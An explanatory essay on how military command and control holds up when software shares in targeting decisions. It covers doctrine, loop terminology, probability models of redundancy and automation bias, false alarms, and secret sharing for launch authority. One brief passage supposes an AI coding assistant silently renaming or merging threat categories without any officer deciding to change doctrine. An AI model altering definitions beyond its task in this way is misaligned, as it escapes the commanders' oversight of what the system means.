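# The reliability of military command and control when authority is shared with software

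## How military authority is divided and shared, and what reliability means

Military command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority and direction over armed forces, together with the people, procedures and equipment used to carry it out. Command is the authority to give a unit a task, and responsibility for the result. Control is managing forces within that authority, for instance by working out what a unit needs and allotting it. *Mission (Command) Complete* (McGiffin, 2024) starts from US doctrine, in which control is part of command. For nuclear weapons, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) separates nuclear command and control, which is the president's authority over nuclear operations, from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which covers the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people used to exercise that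 authority.

Armed forces now give parts of command and control to software. Programs sort sensor data, label vehicles and buildings, propose targets and, in some air-defence systems, fire unless a person intervenes. Sometimes a government openly delegates a task to software. In other cases there is no formal delegation, but software shapes what an officer sees and approves. Formal authority, the right to decide, can therefore differ from effective control, the practical ability to determine what happens. This difference existed long before computers. A general who signs a plan that the staff wrote overnight has full formal authority but less effective control.

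### The steps of one decision

Officers often call the path from detecting a target to striking it the kill chain. McGiffin breaks it into five functions. Sensors collect information, communicators relay it, processors analyse it, a decider picks a course of action and effectors carry it out. Each function is necessary, so a failure in any one breaks the chain. A tank has all five, with optics, an intercom, a gunner who works out the shot, a commander who decides whether to engage, and a gun.

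Analysing authority requires dividing command and control into finer steps, because judging what an object is differs from proposing what to do about it, and because somebody has to check that an order is genuine. Suppose an armoured column halts three kilometres from a brigade's positions. A scout or drone pilot spots it (sensing). Intelligence staff judge that the vehicles are hostile (assessment). Planners propose artillery, drones or waiting (recommendation). The commander chooses one (decision). The gun battery confirms that the order comes from someone entitled to give it (authentication), and the crew fires (execution).

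In conventional forces, authenticating an order may only require recognizing a familiar voice on a secure radio, while nuclear forces use a formal procedure with codes. People also use "authentication" loosely for any human check before a strike. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 used it this way when they warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The strict sense, confirming that an order is genuine, is worth keeping because a genuine order can still specify the wrong target.

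Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, describe a halted column near Bakhmut, Ukraine, in an apparently invented scene. Software has already processed terabytes of drone footage and tagged thousands of targets that day. An intelligence captain sees one alert suggesting that the site may be an artillery staging point and requests a strike without looking at the full feeds. This is decision support because a person still decides whether to request a strike, but software has selected which of several thousand objects that person considers.

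The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, governs weapons that select targets themselves. It classes a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. These include operator-supervised systems, which let a person step in and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

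The table shows who performs each step under four arrangements. Real systems mix them.

| Step | All-human chain | Decision support | Supervised automation | Autonomous execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Scouts, sensor operators | Software merges many feeds | Software | Software |
| Assessment | Intelligence staff | Software labels, staff may check | Software | Software |
| Recommendation | Planning staff | Software ranks options | Software, if the step exists at all | No separate step |
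| Decision | Commander | Commander | Software selects the target, operator can stop it | Software selects, within limits people set beforehand |
| Authentication | Firing unit checks the order | Firing unit checks the order | People check the order to activate | People check the order to activate |
| Execution | Crew | Crew or guided weapon | Weapon, unless the operator intervenes | Weapon |

Software can perform most of the targeting steps without changing a weapon's formal status. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, rank the selected targets and time the shot. It remains semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides which targets to select.

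Even the selection of a target can become unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, which aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it isn't clear whether they are still attacking what the operator selected.

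### Dividing steps and sharing them

Under divided authority, different holders perform different steps of one decision. In the brigade example, the intelligence officer can't fire and the gun crew doesn't choose the target. A fault at any step can stop the action, while an error at an early step passes to people at later steps who may be unable to catch it.

Under shared authority, several holders take part in the same step, and reliability depends on how their decisions are combined. If all must agree, as when two officers must both turn a key, one rogue or mistaken officer can't launch alone. But either officer can block a valid launch, and so can a broken link to either of them. If any one may act, as when several air-defence batteries each have permission to fire at the same aircraft, the force can still respond after losing some of its members, but a single mistaken battery can shoot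 down an airliner. Requiring agreement protects less against error when the holders rely on the same source, because two officers who read the same faulty display will probably make the same mistake.

People and software often share a step in a decision, and the system's design determines how their inputs are combined. Some weapons fire only if the operator approves the software's choice, while others fire on that choice unless the operator objects. If the operator doesn't respond because they are distracted, overloaded or cut off, the first kind of weapon will not fire but the second will.

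### Two failures, and the always/never problem

A command chain can go wrong in two ways. In a failure to act, nobody carries out a genuine, valid order. In a wrongful action, someone uses force without a valid order, or on an order or target that rests on false information. Reliability therefore needs at least two measures, because a command chain that never used force would avoid every wrongful action but fail to carry out any valid order to fire.

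The directive contains a version of this point. It defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. It also states that minimising failures doesn't mean reducing risk as far as possible by never engaging anything. But because the definition depends on intention, it is narrower than wrongful action. Kamien (2026), in *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield*, imagines a database that still lists a building as a military facility after it has become an elementary school. A commander who strikes it has hit the intended building, so the strike is clearly a wrongful action, but whether it counts as an unintended engagement is debatable.

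Nuclear strategists call the tension between the two failures the always/never problem, in which nuclear weapons should always launch on a proper order and never without one. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) describes the two sides as preparing an arsenal for conflict and building barriers against unwanted use. Measures on the "always" side are called positive control and include spare communication links, alert crews and protected command posts. Negative control covers the "never" side with locks, codes, two-person rules and restrictions on who may hold a complete weapon.

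Some improvements, such as a clearer radio link or a more accurate sensor, help both to prevent unwanted use of a weapon and to ensure it can be used when ordered. Many procedural choices help with one aim at the expense of the other. An extra code reduces the chance of unauthorised use but is one more thing that can go missing in an attack. Pre-delegation, which means passing authority down the chain before a crisis, guards against the loss of the leadership but gives more people the power to use the weapon. A chapter in *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, edited by George Perkovich and Ariel Levite, describes pre-delegation as something leaders would much prefer to avoid, because they authorise military action without knowing exactly when or how commanders will use the permission. The trade-off is harder to manage when time is short. Shanahan notes that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate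 in some nuclear scenarios, but only minutes if they plan to launch on warning of an attack.

Conventional forces face the same tension, and they don't always choose caution. The directive normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they select only objects as targets. This is probably because failing to stop an incoming missile can kill the crew, while mistakenly shooting at an object usually does less harm.

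### One commander, and how much that commander decides

Unity of command is the principle that every force answers to a single commander, who has the authority to direct all the forces working toward a common purpose. It is meant to prevent the problems that arise with two superiors, who can issue contradictory orders, each assume that the other is handling a matter, and blame each other afterwards. Dividing the steps of a decision among several holders is compatible with the principle as long as they all answer to the same commander. Sharing a step is harder to reconcile with it, because two holders then have authority over the same step.

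A collision at sea in August 2017 shows this strain, though no weapon was involved. The US destroyer John S. McCain was crossing the Singapore Strait with its touch-screen steering system in a backup mode that let other stations take over the steering unilaterally, so in the terms used above, any one could act. Steering passed inadvertently from the helm to a second station, which confused the crew, and the ship turned into the path of a tanker. Ten sailors died in the collision, which *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) recounts. The Navy blamed the crew, while the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design had made the crew's errors more likely.

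Unity of command allows a commander to leave some decisions to subordinates. Most Western armies aspire to mission command, under which a superior sets out what to achieve and why, and subordinates work out how. NATO's definition combines centralised intent with decentralised execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, objects that this can be read too weakly, since even Russia's rigid "detailed command" leaves execution to lower units. It argues that only the intent should be set at the top, and that subordinates should decide as freely as possible within it. Mission command goes back to 19th-century Prussian generals, whose armies had become too fast and too spread out for one headquarters to direct.

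Software does not fit easily into mission command. The American strategist John Boyd described mission command as a contract in which the subordinate serves the superior's intent and receives wide freedom in return. McGiffin lists seven conditions for it, including competence, mutual trust and disciplined initiative. A program can be highly competent in the situations its developers tested, but it is much less clear what disciplined initiative would mean for a program. The Defence Horizon article also points out that a court can punish a commander but not a robot. Someone in the chain of command has to answer for what the software did, and that person may have had little say in it.

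### Where software moves authority

One shift in authority is toward software that filters and ranks information. Matei and Reed welcome this shift. They cite research showing that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse, and they conclude that commanders need less data, better chosen. In their view, software should condense data from the field and send each level of command only what it needs. By their account, processing satellite imagery for strike recommendations once took 12 hours and now takes less than a minute with the Maven Smart System, a US targeting platform. Tucker reported in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) that a newer tool, built from software agents, aims to give commanders fresh target options within seconds.

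The worry is that whoever picks the options has already made much of the decision. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, describes a human who stays nominally in charge but works within limits that machines increasingly shape. It cites reports from Gaza that officers approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds, in practice checking only that the person was male.

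Human staffs have always filtered the data that commanders see, but a commander can ask a staff officer what was left out and why, and two staffs will usually leave out different things. A single program that serves every headquarters can leave out the same things everywhere. Shanahan sees a related danger in nuclear decisions, even if governments keep AI out of the nuclear systems themselves. AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems may skew the information that reaches a president, and the president may not know it.

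US rules have been slow to cover software that recommends targets. Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems and expressly excludes systems that are not weapons, so a program that only recommends targets can fall outside it. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would have extended the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. By contrast, the Pentagon had approved a new targeting doctrine in April that gave AI a larger role in designating targets, according to Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report on internal documents. A software company's blog post, Wondrasek's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (2026), quotes the doctrine as covering "systems where AI initiates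 actions with human monitoring".

Authority can also move up the ranks. If armies delegated because headquarters was too far away to see and too slow to respond, then a network that lets headquarters see everything removes that reason for delegating. McGiffin draws this conclusion about the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services. Under that plan, McGiffin argues, intermediate headquarters become cumbersome and autonomous platforms may begin to replace subordinate units, which would shift command back up the chain. Matei and Reed, who want to preserve mission command, concede that a clear view of the battlefield can tempt senior leaders to micromanage every tactical decision. The French Army has already observed that some centralising digital tools can slow or discourage initiative at lower levels, according to the Defence Horizon article.

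The technology can also move decisions to lower levels. The same article argues that jamming and cyberattack favour small units with their own onboard software, because they may lose contact with a distant headquarters when they need it. Project Ploughshares describes Russia's Svod, a system that merges battlefield data, as an attempt to speed up decisions at lower levels after rigid central command had performed badly in Ukraine. These arguments rest mostly on doctrine and early experience, and nobody in this literature measures how often senior officers override junior ones. A force that waits for headquarters will fail to act when the link breaks, unless someone at a lower level still has the authority to decide and is used to doing so.

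The last shift moves authority out of the armed forces, toward developers and vendors. A command platform has to sort the world into categories before it can display anything. Engineers call these categories and the relationships between them an ontology. The ontology defines, for example, what counts as a threat, when a unit is ready and where escalation begins. Kamien argues that in current US platforms these definitions are often proprietary to the contractor, and that software engineers without military or regional expertise may write them. Officers rarely see the definitions and tend to assume that they match published doctrine.

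He gives the example of a threshold for "pre-crisis signaling" that engineers tuned to one adversary in one region. A different adversary moves its forces in a way that an experienced analyst recognises as preparation for an attack. The display shows green where the analyst would call it amber, but she can't show the commander where the software's assumptions differ from her judgment, because the categories are secret. The definitions can also drift. An AI coding assistant tidying up a program may rename a category or merge two thresholds for consistency, without any officer deciding to change the doctrine.

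US law already requires major new systems to have open interfaces, so that components from different suppliers fit together. Kamien objects that two platforms can exchange data perfectly and still use different definitions of "readiness". Congress has since chartered a body within the Pentagon to set baseline definitions, but he considers it undeveloped and not yet connected to the command platforms that matter most. He founded and runs a company that sells intelligence and wargaming products to national security clients, and he discloses an interest in how defence contracts turn out. His examples are also hypothetical, but the mechanism is plausible, and in the McCain collision design choices made ashore did shape what a crew could do at sea. DiNapoli notes that the Navy charged the ship's captain with homicide, while nobody responsible for developing or deploying the steering system faced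 any known consequences.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate usually reduces all this to three phrases. A human "in the loop" must give a command before the weapon fires. A human "on the loop" watches the weapon and can override it. When the human is "out of the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets without human input. According to Just Security, "in the loop" roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, and "on the loop" is closest to its operator-supervised category.

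The phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are useful for stating who has the right to approve or stop a shot. They are much less useful for describing control, partly because a person's place depends on which task is treated as the loop. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control, who is in the loop if the task is driving the car but on it if the task is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The US Air Force is developing drones that will fly alongside a crewed fighter while its pilot "calls plays", and the pilot's place in the loop is just as debatable. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, has counted a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop.

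The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" set no minimum for what the human must know or be able to do. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on counts as in the loop. C-RAM, a US Army gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, has an operator who certifies each target, but the time available is so short that some critics regard the operator as out of the loop in practice. Which phrase applies also depends on policy, not just on the technology. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to fly a whole mission with an operator on the loop, supervising it. Its chief executive said in 2023 that operators still made the final call on each target, which would put them in the loop.

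Philosopher Peter Asaro, cited by DiNapoli, has proposed a more demanding test, under which the person must be trained, well informed and accountable, and must have enough time to deliberate. Official standards are looser. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and the United Kingdom requires "appropriate human oversight". Neither phrase specifies how much time or information the person must have. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and its surroundings.

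## Mathematical models of shared decisions

Simple probability gives a first estimate of how often a shared decision will go wrong, and in which direction. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, used safes to illustrate the two basic rules, "either may act" and "both must agree", in *Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* (1991). Two people who both know the combination of an ordinary safe can each open it alone. For critical command information, the US military commonly uses safes with two combination locks, and each of two officers knows the combination to a different lock.

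### Holders who err independently

Suppose each holder makes two kinds of mistake at fixed rates. When there is no valid reason to use force, a holder wrongly approves it with probability *a*. When a valid order has arrived, a holder refuses it, or can't respond, with probability *b*. Assume for now that the holders err independently, so one holder's mistake doesn't change the probability that another will make one.

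If all *n* holders must agree, a wrongful action requires every one of them to err. With independent errors, the rate of wrongful action is aⁿ. A valid order goes through only if everyone approves it, which happens with probability (1 − b)ⁿ, so the rate of failure to act is 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ. If any one holder may act alone, one mistaken holder is enough for a wrongful action, so the rate of wrongful action is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. A failure to act then requires everyone to refuse, which happens at a rate of bⁿ.

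In an illustrative case, one officer acts wrongfully in *a* = 0.01 of the cases where the officer should hold fire, and fails to carry out *b* = 0.05 of valid orders. If two officers must agree, the rate of wrongful action falls to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, a hundredth of the rate for one officer, but they fail to carry out 0.0975 of valid orders, almost twice the rate for one. If either officer may act alone, the rate of failure to act is only 0.0025, but the rate of wrongful action is 0.0199, almost twice the rate for one officer.

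One intermediate rule lets any two of three officers act. A wrongful action then needs at least two to err. There are three possible pairs, so the rate is 3*a*²(1 − *a*) + *a*³, or about 0.0003. The same formula with *b* in place of *a* gives a failure rate of about 0.007.

| Rule | Wrongful action | Failure to act |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Both of two must agree | 0.0001 | 0.0975 |
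| Either of two may act | 0.0199 | 0.0025 |
| All of three must agree | 0.000001 | 0.143 |
| Any of three may act | 0.030 | 0.0001 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.007 |
| Three of five | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

A two-of-three rule does better than a single officer on both measures, as would any majority rule if each holder of authority errs less than half the time. The formula doesn't account for the need to have a third person available, reachable and informed, or for the time it takes to collect votes.

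The choice between "both" and "either" depends on how bad each failure is and how often each kind of occasion arises. Suppose false occasions and valid orders are equally common. Changing the rule from "either" to "both" then prevents 0.0198 wrongful actions per false occasion and adds 0.095 failures per valid order, so the change is worthwhile only if a wrongful action is at least 4.8 times as bad as a failure to act. Compared with this example, the case for "both" is much stronger for nuclear weapons in peacetime, when false occasions vastly outnumber valid orders, and may be weaker for a ship's gun under missile attack.

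*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) models how an organisation's structure combines the errors of people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, while in a polyarchy any of several units can approve it alone. A hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees, and works out how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree. It also accounts for the cost of each extra evaluation, much of which, in a command chain, is delay.

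Political scientists came to the subject by studying public agencies. Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication in government, usually condemned as waste, can make it more reliable. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) extends Landau's theory to cover two kinds of error and applies it to NASA. NASA could launch an unsafe shuttle or ground a safe one, and a structure that guards well against one of these errors may make the other more likely. Adding an office that must approve each launch helps prevent unsafe launches, while adding one that can authorise a launch on its own makes them more likely. A recommendation to add redundancy is therefore incomplete without a rule for combining the offices' decisions.

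Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, applied the approach to the whole US nuclear command system, including its sensors, communication links, computers and the coded locks on the weapons. They propose a way to compute the chance of an accidental strike and the chance of being unable to respond under each of four launch policies, which range from waiting until warheads land to launching on warning alone. Waiting longer gives stronger evidence of an attack but leaves the forces and their command links more exposed to destruction. They call their treatment of which forces would survive "very crude", so the method is more useful than any particular number it produces.

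These papers use different labels for the same errors. Statisticians usually call a false alarm a Type I error and a miss a Type II error, but parts of the nuclear warning literature reverse the terms.

### Holders who copy each other

The favorable numbers in the table depend on the holders deciding independently. Real holders rarely do, because they read the same displays, went through the same training and can often see each other's decisions.

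If the second officer copies the first with probability *c* and otherwise judges independently, the rate of wrongful action under "both must agree" becomes a × [c + (1 − c)a], where *a* is the rate for one officer. With *a* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.8, this is about 0.008, which is some eighty times the rate for two independent officers (0.0001) and only slightly below the rate for one officer alone. Copying also lowers the rate of failure to act from 0.0975 to about 0.06, close to that of one officer, because the second officer less often blocks a colleague who is right.

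Even if the second officer copies only one time in ten, wrongful action is about eleven times as frequent as it would be if the officers decided independently. Adding more officers helps little. If five officers must all agree and four of them each copy the first with probability 0.8, they still act wrongly at a rate of 0.004, which is forty times the rate for two independent officers.

A shared source of error is even harder to remove. If a faulty display shows every officer the same convincing false picture in one case in a thousand, the rate of wrongful action can't fall below 0.001, however many officers must agree. Engineers call this a common-cause or common-mode failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards together. In 1982 volcanic ash near Jakarta stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747, an aircraft that can fly fairly safely on one. Multiplying the four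 engines' individual failure rates would have given an extremely small chance of that happening.

Slides from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018) summarise a 1987 analysis of nuclear warning by Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary. Carter thought it very unlikely that redundant sensors would give false information at the same time unless they shared a failure mode, in which case the system might defeat itself.

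The same formula applies when the first holder is a program and the second is the person who checks it. Suppose software examines 10,000 harmless vehicles and wrongly marks 100 of them as targets. A reviewer who judges each of the 100 afresh, with the same 1% error rate, approves one. A reviewer who accepts the software's answer four times in five and otherwise judges afresh approves about 80. The two reviewers are formally equivalent, since a human approves every strike in both cases. The value of *c* has to come from experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Presumably *c* rises when the reviewer has seconds per target and no other source of information.

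A reviewer who sees only what the software has marked also can't correct its omissions. If the software misses 5% of genuine targets, the overall miss rate will be at least 5%, however careful the reviewer is.

Suppose an operator is too busy to respond one time in five, and judges independently the rest of the time. If the weapon needs the operator's approval, the probability of wrongful action is only 0.00008, but 28% of valid engagements fail. If the weapon fires unless the operator objects, an operator who doesn't respond has the same effect as one who copies the software's decision. Failures then drop to about 9%, but the probability of wrongful action rises to about 0.002, some 26 times higher.

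An independent checker can prevent more errors than a more accurate one who often copies the source. Suppose a source errs 1% of the time. If an officer with the same error rate checks it but copies it with probability 0.8, the joint error rate is 0.008. If the checker errs 5% of the time but works from separate information, the joint error rate is 0.0005, one-sixteenth as high. Adding a second program may not provide this kind of independence, because different language models tend to make some of the same mistakes.

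### When extra safeguards backfire

So far, extra holders have brought smaller benefits than the simple formula predicted, and they can also do net harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts told the US Congress that nuclear sites needed more guards. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that the extra guards might leave the sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

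Sagan's first reason is that an added component can itself cause a common-mode failure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) explains this with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A second engine protects against the first one stopping, but every engine can also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Suppose, using invented figures, that each engine stops on one flight in a thousand and catches fire on one flight in a million. With one engine, the chance of disaster is about 1,000 in a million. With two, it falls to about 3 in a million, of which 2 come from fire. A third engine brings no improvement, and a fourth increases the risk. Similarly, each additional guard adds a small chance of hiring an insider who works for the attackers. Giving another officer or program the ability to launch also gives an enemy another target to bribe, deceive or hack.

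Sagan's second reason is social shirking, in which people do less when they believe that others will do the job. Bystanders, for example, are less likely to report a crime when many others have seen it. A possible case is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the craft. The design specialist Don Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the cause, though this is a guess from one accident. The same could happen in a targeting cell, where an analyst may assume that the software has already checked for schools while the software's developers assume that the analyst will.

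The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take more risks. Norman's example is a mechanical system with a backup limit detector, whose operators run past the first limit because they expect the second to catch them. Shirking and overcompensation both raise *a*. Suppose a single careful officer has an error rate of 0.01, and two officers who must agree each become ten times more careless. Their joint error rate is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, the same as the single officer's, and they still block more valid orders.

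Norman adds a problem that Sagan doesn't list, which is that the most dedicated workers will bypass a safeguard if it gets in the way of their work. They prop open locked doors and write down long passwords. Staff at a command post who are under pressure to respond quickly have the same reason to bypass a slow confirmation step.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, shows that the strength of these effects depends heavily on an assumption for which there are no public data. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, one guard alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one successful guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards are about 84% effective as a team, but the team's effectiveness then falls to zero at six guards. Bunn instead has each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness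 by 15% of its current value. The team's effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with four or five guards and declines slowly afterwards. If the reduction is 5%, the team's effectiveness climbs to nearly 100% and stays there well past fifteen guards.

Bunn finds the gentler curves more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't believe that effectiveness collapses beyond a handful of guards. That is weak evidence by itself, because an organisation can overstaff for years without learning whether the extra people help. Bunn also gives three better arguments. Guards who expect to be outgunned may run, so reinforcements can make each of them more willing to fight. A bigger force can assign two people to every critical task. And if three attackers have help from one traitor among the guards, that traitor is a serious threat to a force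 of five but probably not to a force of twenty.

Other critics thought that Sagan had overstated the dangers of redundancy, or doubted that guards count as redundant parts, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. Ghaffarzadegan tested the three mechanisms in a computer simulation in which officials keep hiring guards until the public feels safe. Insiders made security fall after an initial rise, because the officials hired more guards without expanding their capacity to supervise them. The officials responded by hiring still more, until they reached their budget limit. Shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. Overcompensation did not reverse the gain in security by itself, but it left the system with so little margin that an insider easily could. The simulation shows what follows from Sagan's assumptions, but not how large the effects are at a real site. To measure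 them, Bunn recommends mock attacks on guard forces of different sizes.

Sagan and Bunn disagree less about shared command than they appear to. Sagan's argument is a reason against adding more checkers of the same kind, while Bunn's reply supports adding people who bring something new, such as a second person to watch an insider. A check still helps if it uses different sensors and the person doing it commits to an answer before seeing the first one and is accountable for their own judgment. These conditions lower *c* and keep *a* from rising. Meeting them takes money and time, which is probably why organisations so often just require another signature.

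### Why most alarms of a rare attack are false

The error rates given so far describe how holders behave on a given occasion, but a leader facing an alarm needs to know the probability that the alarm is real. That probability depends on how common attacks are, and when attacks are rare, it can be low even with excellent sensors.

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack beginning in any given hour is 1 in 10 million. The warning system detects 99% of attacks, and in an hour without an attack it gives a false alarm with probability 1 in 100,000, or about once every eleven years. Over 10 million hours there will be, on average, one attack and 100 false alarms, so an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real.

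The general formula is Bayes' rule. The probability that an alarm is real equals the rate of true alarms divided by the rate of all alarms:

(0.99 × 0.0000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.01

Subtracting the few hours with an attack makes no visible difference to the result. Perfect detection would leave the probability that an alarm is real at about 1%, because false alarms would still far outnumber real ones. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it to about 9%.

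The same arithmetic applies to targeting software. If 10 of the 10,000 vehicles in a region are missile launchers, and a program finds 99% of the launchers but mislabels 1% of the other vehicles as launchers, it will flag about 10 launchers and 100 other vehicles. About ten out of eleven alerts would be wrong, even though the developer could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy.

A second sensor can make a warning much more reliable if its errors are independent of the first's. When two such sensors with the rates above both report an attack in the same hour, the chance that it is real is 99.9%, compared with 1% for a single report. If the second sensor instead repeats the first with probability 0.8, the chance is only 1.2%. A president might not be able to distinguish the two cases, because both produce two warnings from two systems.

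Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, build this kind of agreement into a model of US and Russian warning. They use a fault tree, a diagram that connects events with "and" and "or". In its main branch, an inadvertent launch requires a false alarm, officials who promote it to the highest level, and a leader who decides to fire. Under a "launch on warning" posture, a report from either satellites or radar is enough for leaders to consider launching, while "launch under attack" requires reports from both. Waiting for both rules out more false alarms but uses up decision time, which ranges from as much as half an hour for an intercontinental missile to effectively nothing for one from a nearby submarine.

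Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries require alarms from two kinds of sensor in calm periods but only one in a crisis. They acknowledge that the actual practice is uncertain, perhaps because planners want it to be. Bayes' rule partly justifies this switch. If the chance of attack in a crisis rises to 1 in 10,000 per hour, a single alarm from the same system has about a 91% chance of being real. The extra confidence comes entirely from the leaders' estimate of what the enemy is about to do, since the sensor is no more reliable than before. If they overestimate the threat, they will believe a false alarm just when they have stopped requiring a second kind of sensor to confirm it.

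That estimate is the weakest number in the calculation. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats probability as a degree of belief, and warns that the figures may be "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence behind them. No country has ever suffered a large nuclear missile attack, so there is no past rate to use. Reasonable analysts could put the chance of an attack at 1 in a billion per hour or at 1 in 100,000. At the first figure, about 1 in 10,000 alarms from the system above would be real, and at the second, about half would be.

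*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) models an intelligence analyst who has seen some signs of an attack and must choose between alerting a decision maker now and waiting to learn more. The analyst has to consider the prior probability of an attack and whether the signals are correlated. Ten reports derived from one intercepted message deserve little more weight than the message itself, and software that merges many feeds into one display can hide the reports' common origin.

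### Splitting a key among several holders

The rules in the first table are only as strong as the means of enforcing them. A two-lock safe enforces "both must agree", but rules such as "any six of eleven" require too many mechanical locks to be practical. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five there must be a lock that the group can't open, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

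The cryptographer Adi Shamir replaced the locks with a polynomial. The idea is easiest to see when any two holders should be able to act together. It takes two points to determine a straight line, so a dealer hides the secret as the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, chooses the slope at random and gives each holder one point on the line.

Suppose the secret code is 42 and the random slope is 17, so the line is 42 + 17x. Officer 1 receives the line's value at x = 1, which is 59. Officer 2 receives the value at x = 2, which is 76, and Officer 3 receives the value at x = 3, which is 93. If Officers 1 and 3 combine their numbers, they find that the line rises by 34 over two steps, so its slope is 17. Subtracting 17 from 59 gives the code, 42. Any other pair gets the same answer.

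A single officer learns nothing about the code if the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number, as hours wrap around on a clock. With the prime 97, Officer 1's value of 59 fits every possible code from 0 to 96, because for each code there is exactly one slope that would produce 59, so all 97 codes are equally likely. A real system would use an enormous prime to make guessing hopeless. To require three holders, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a polynomial of degree *k* − 1 lets any *k* of *n* holders recover the secret, while *k* − 1 of them know no more about it than an outsider.

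This lets a designer choose the balance between the two failures. Shamir recommends setting *n* at 2k − 1, for instance three of five. The holders can then recover the key after losing any two shares, but an enemy who steals two of the remaining three cannot. Shamir observes that a rule of mutual consent gives each member a veto that can paralyse the group, whereas a threshold lets a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block. A designer can also give some holders more shares than others. In Shamir's example of a company that signs cheques, the president gets three shares, each vice-president two and other executives one, so the president can sign alone.

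Simmons took these schemes into military command. Sandia Lab News (2024) recounts that in the 1960s he led a group, under a mandate from President Kennedy, to bring US nuclear weapons in Europe under what he called positive control. He described this as "separating the possession of a nuclear weapon from the ability to use it". (In the terms used earlier, this is negative control.)

The main example in Simmons's *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* is a missile battery with twelve officers. In normal times only a superior commander can enable a launch, and the twelve officers can't do so even together. An enemy could disable the battery with a surprise attack on the commander, which Simmons calls a decapitation attack. The commander could enable the missiles in advance as part of a high alert, but an unwanted launch is most likely during a high alert. Simmons wants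 the commander to be able to delegate launch authority to any two of the twelve officers acting together, and to withdraw it later.

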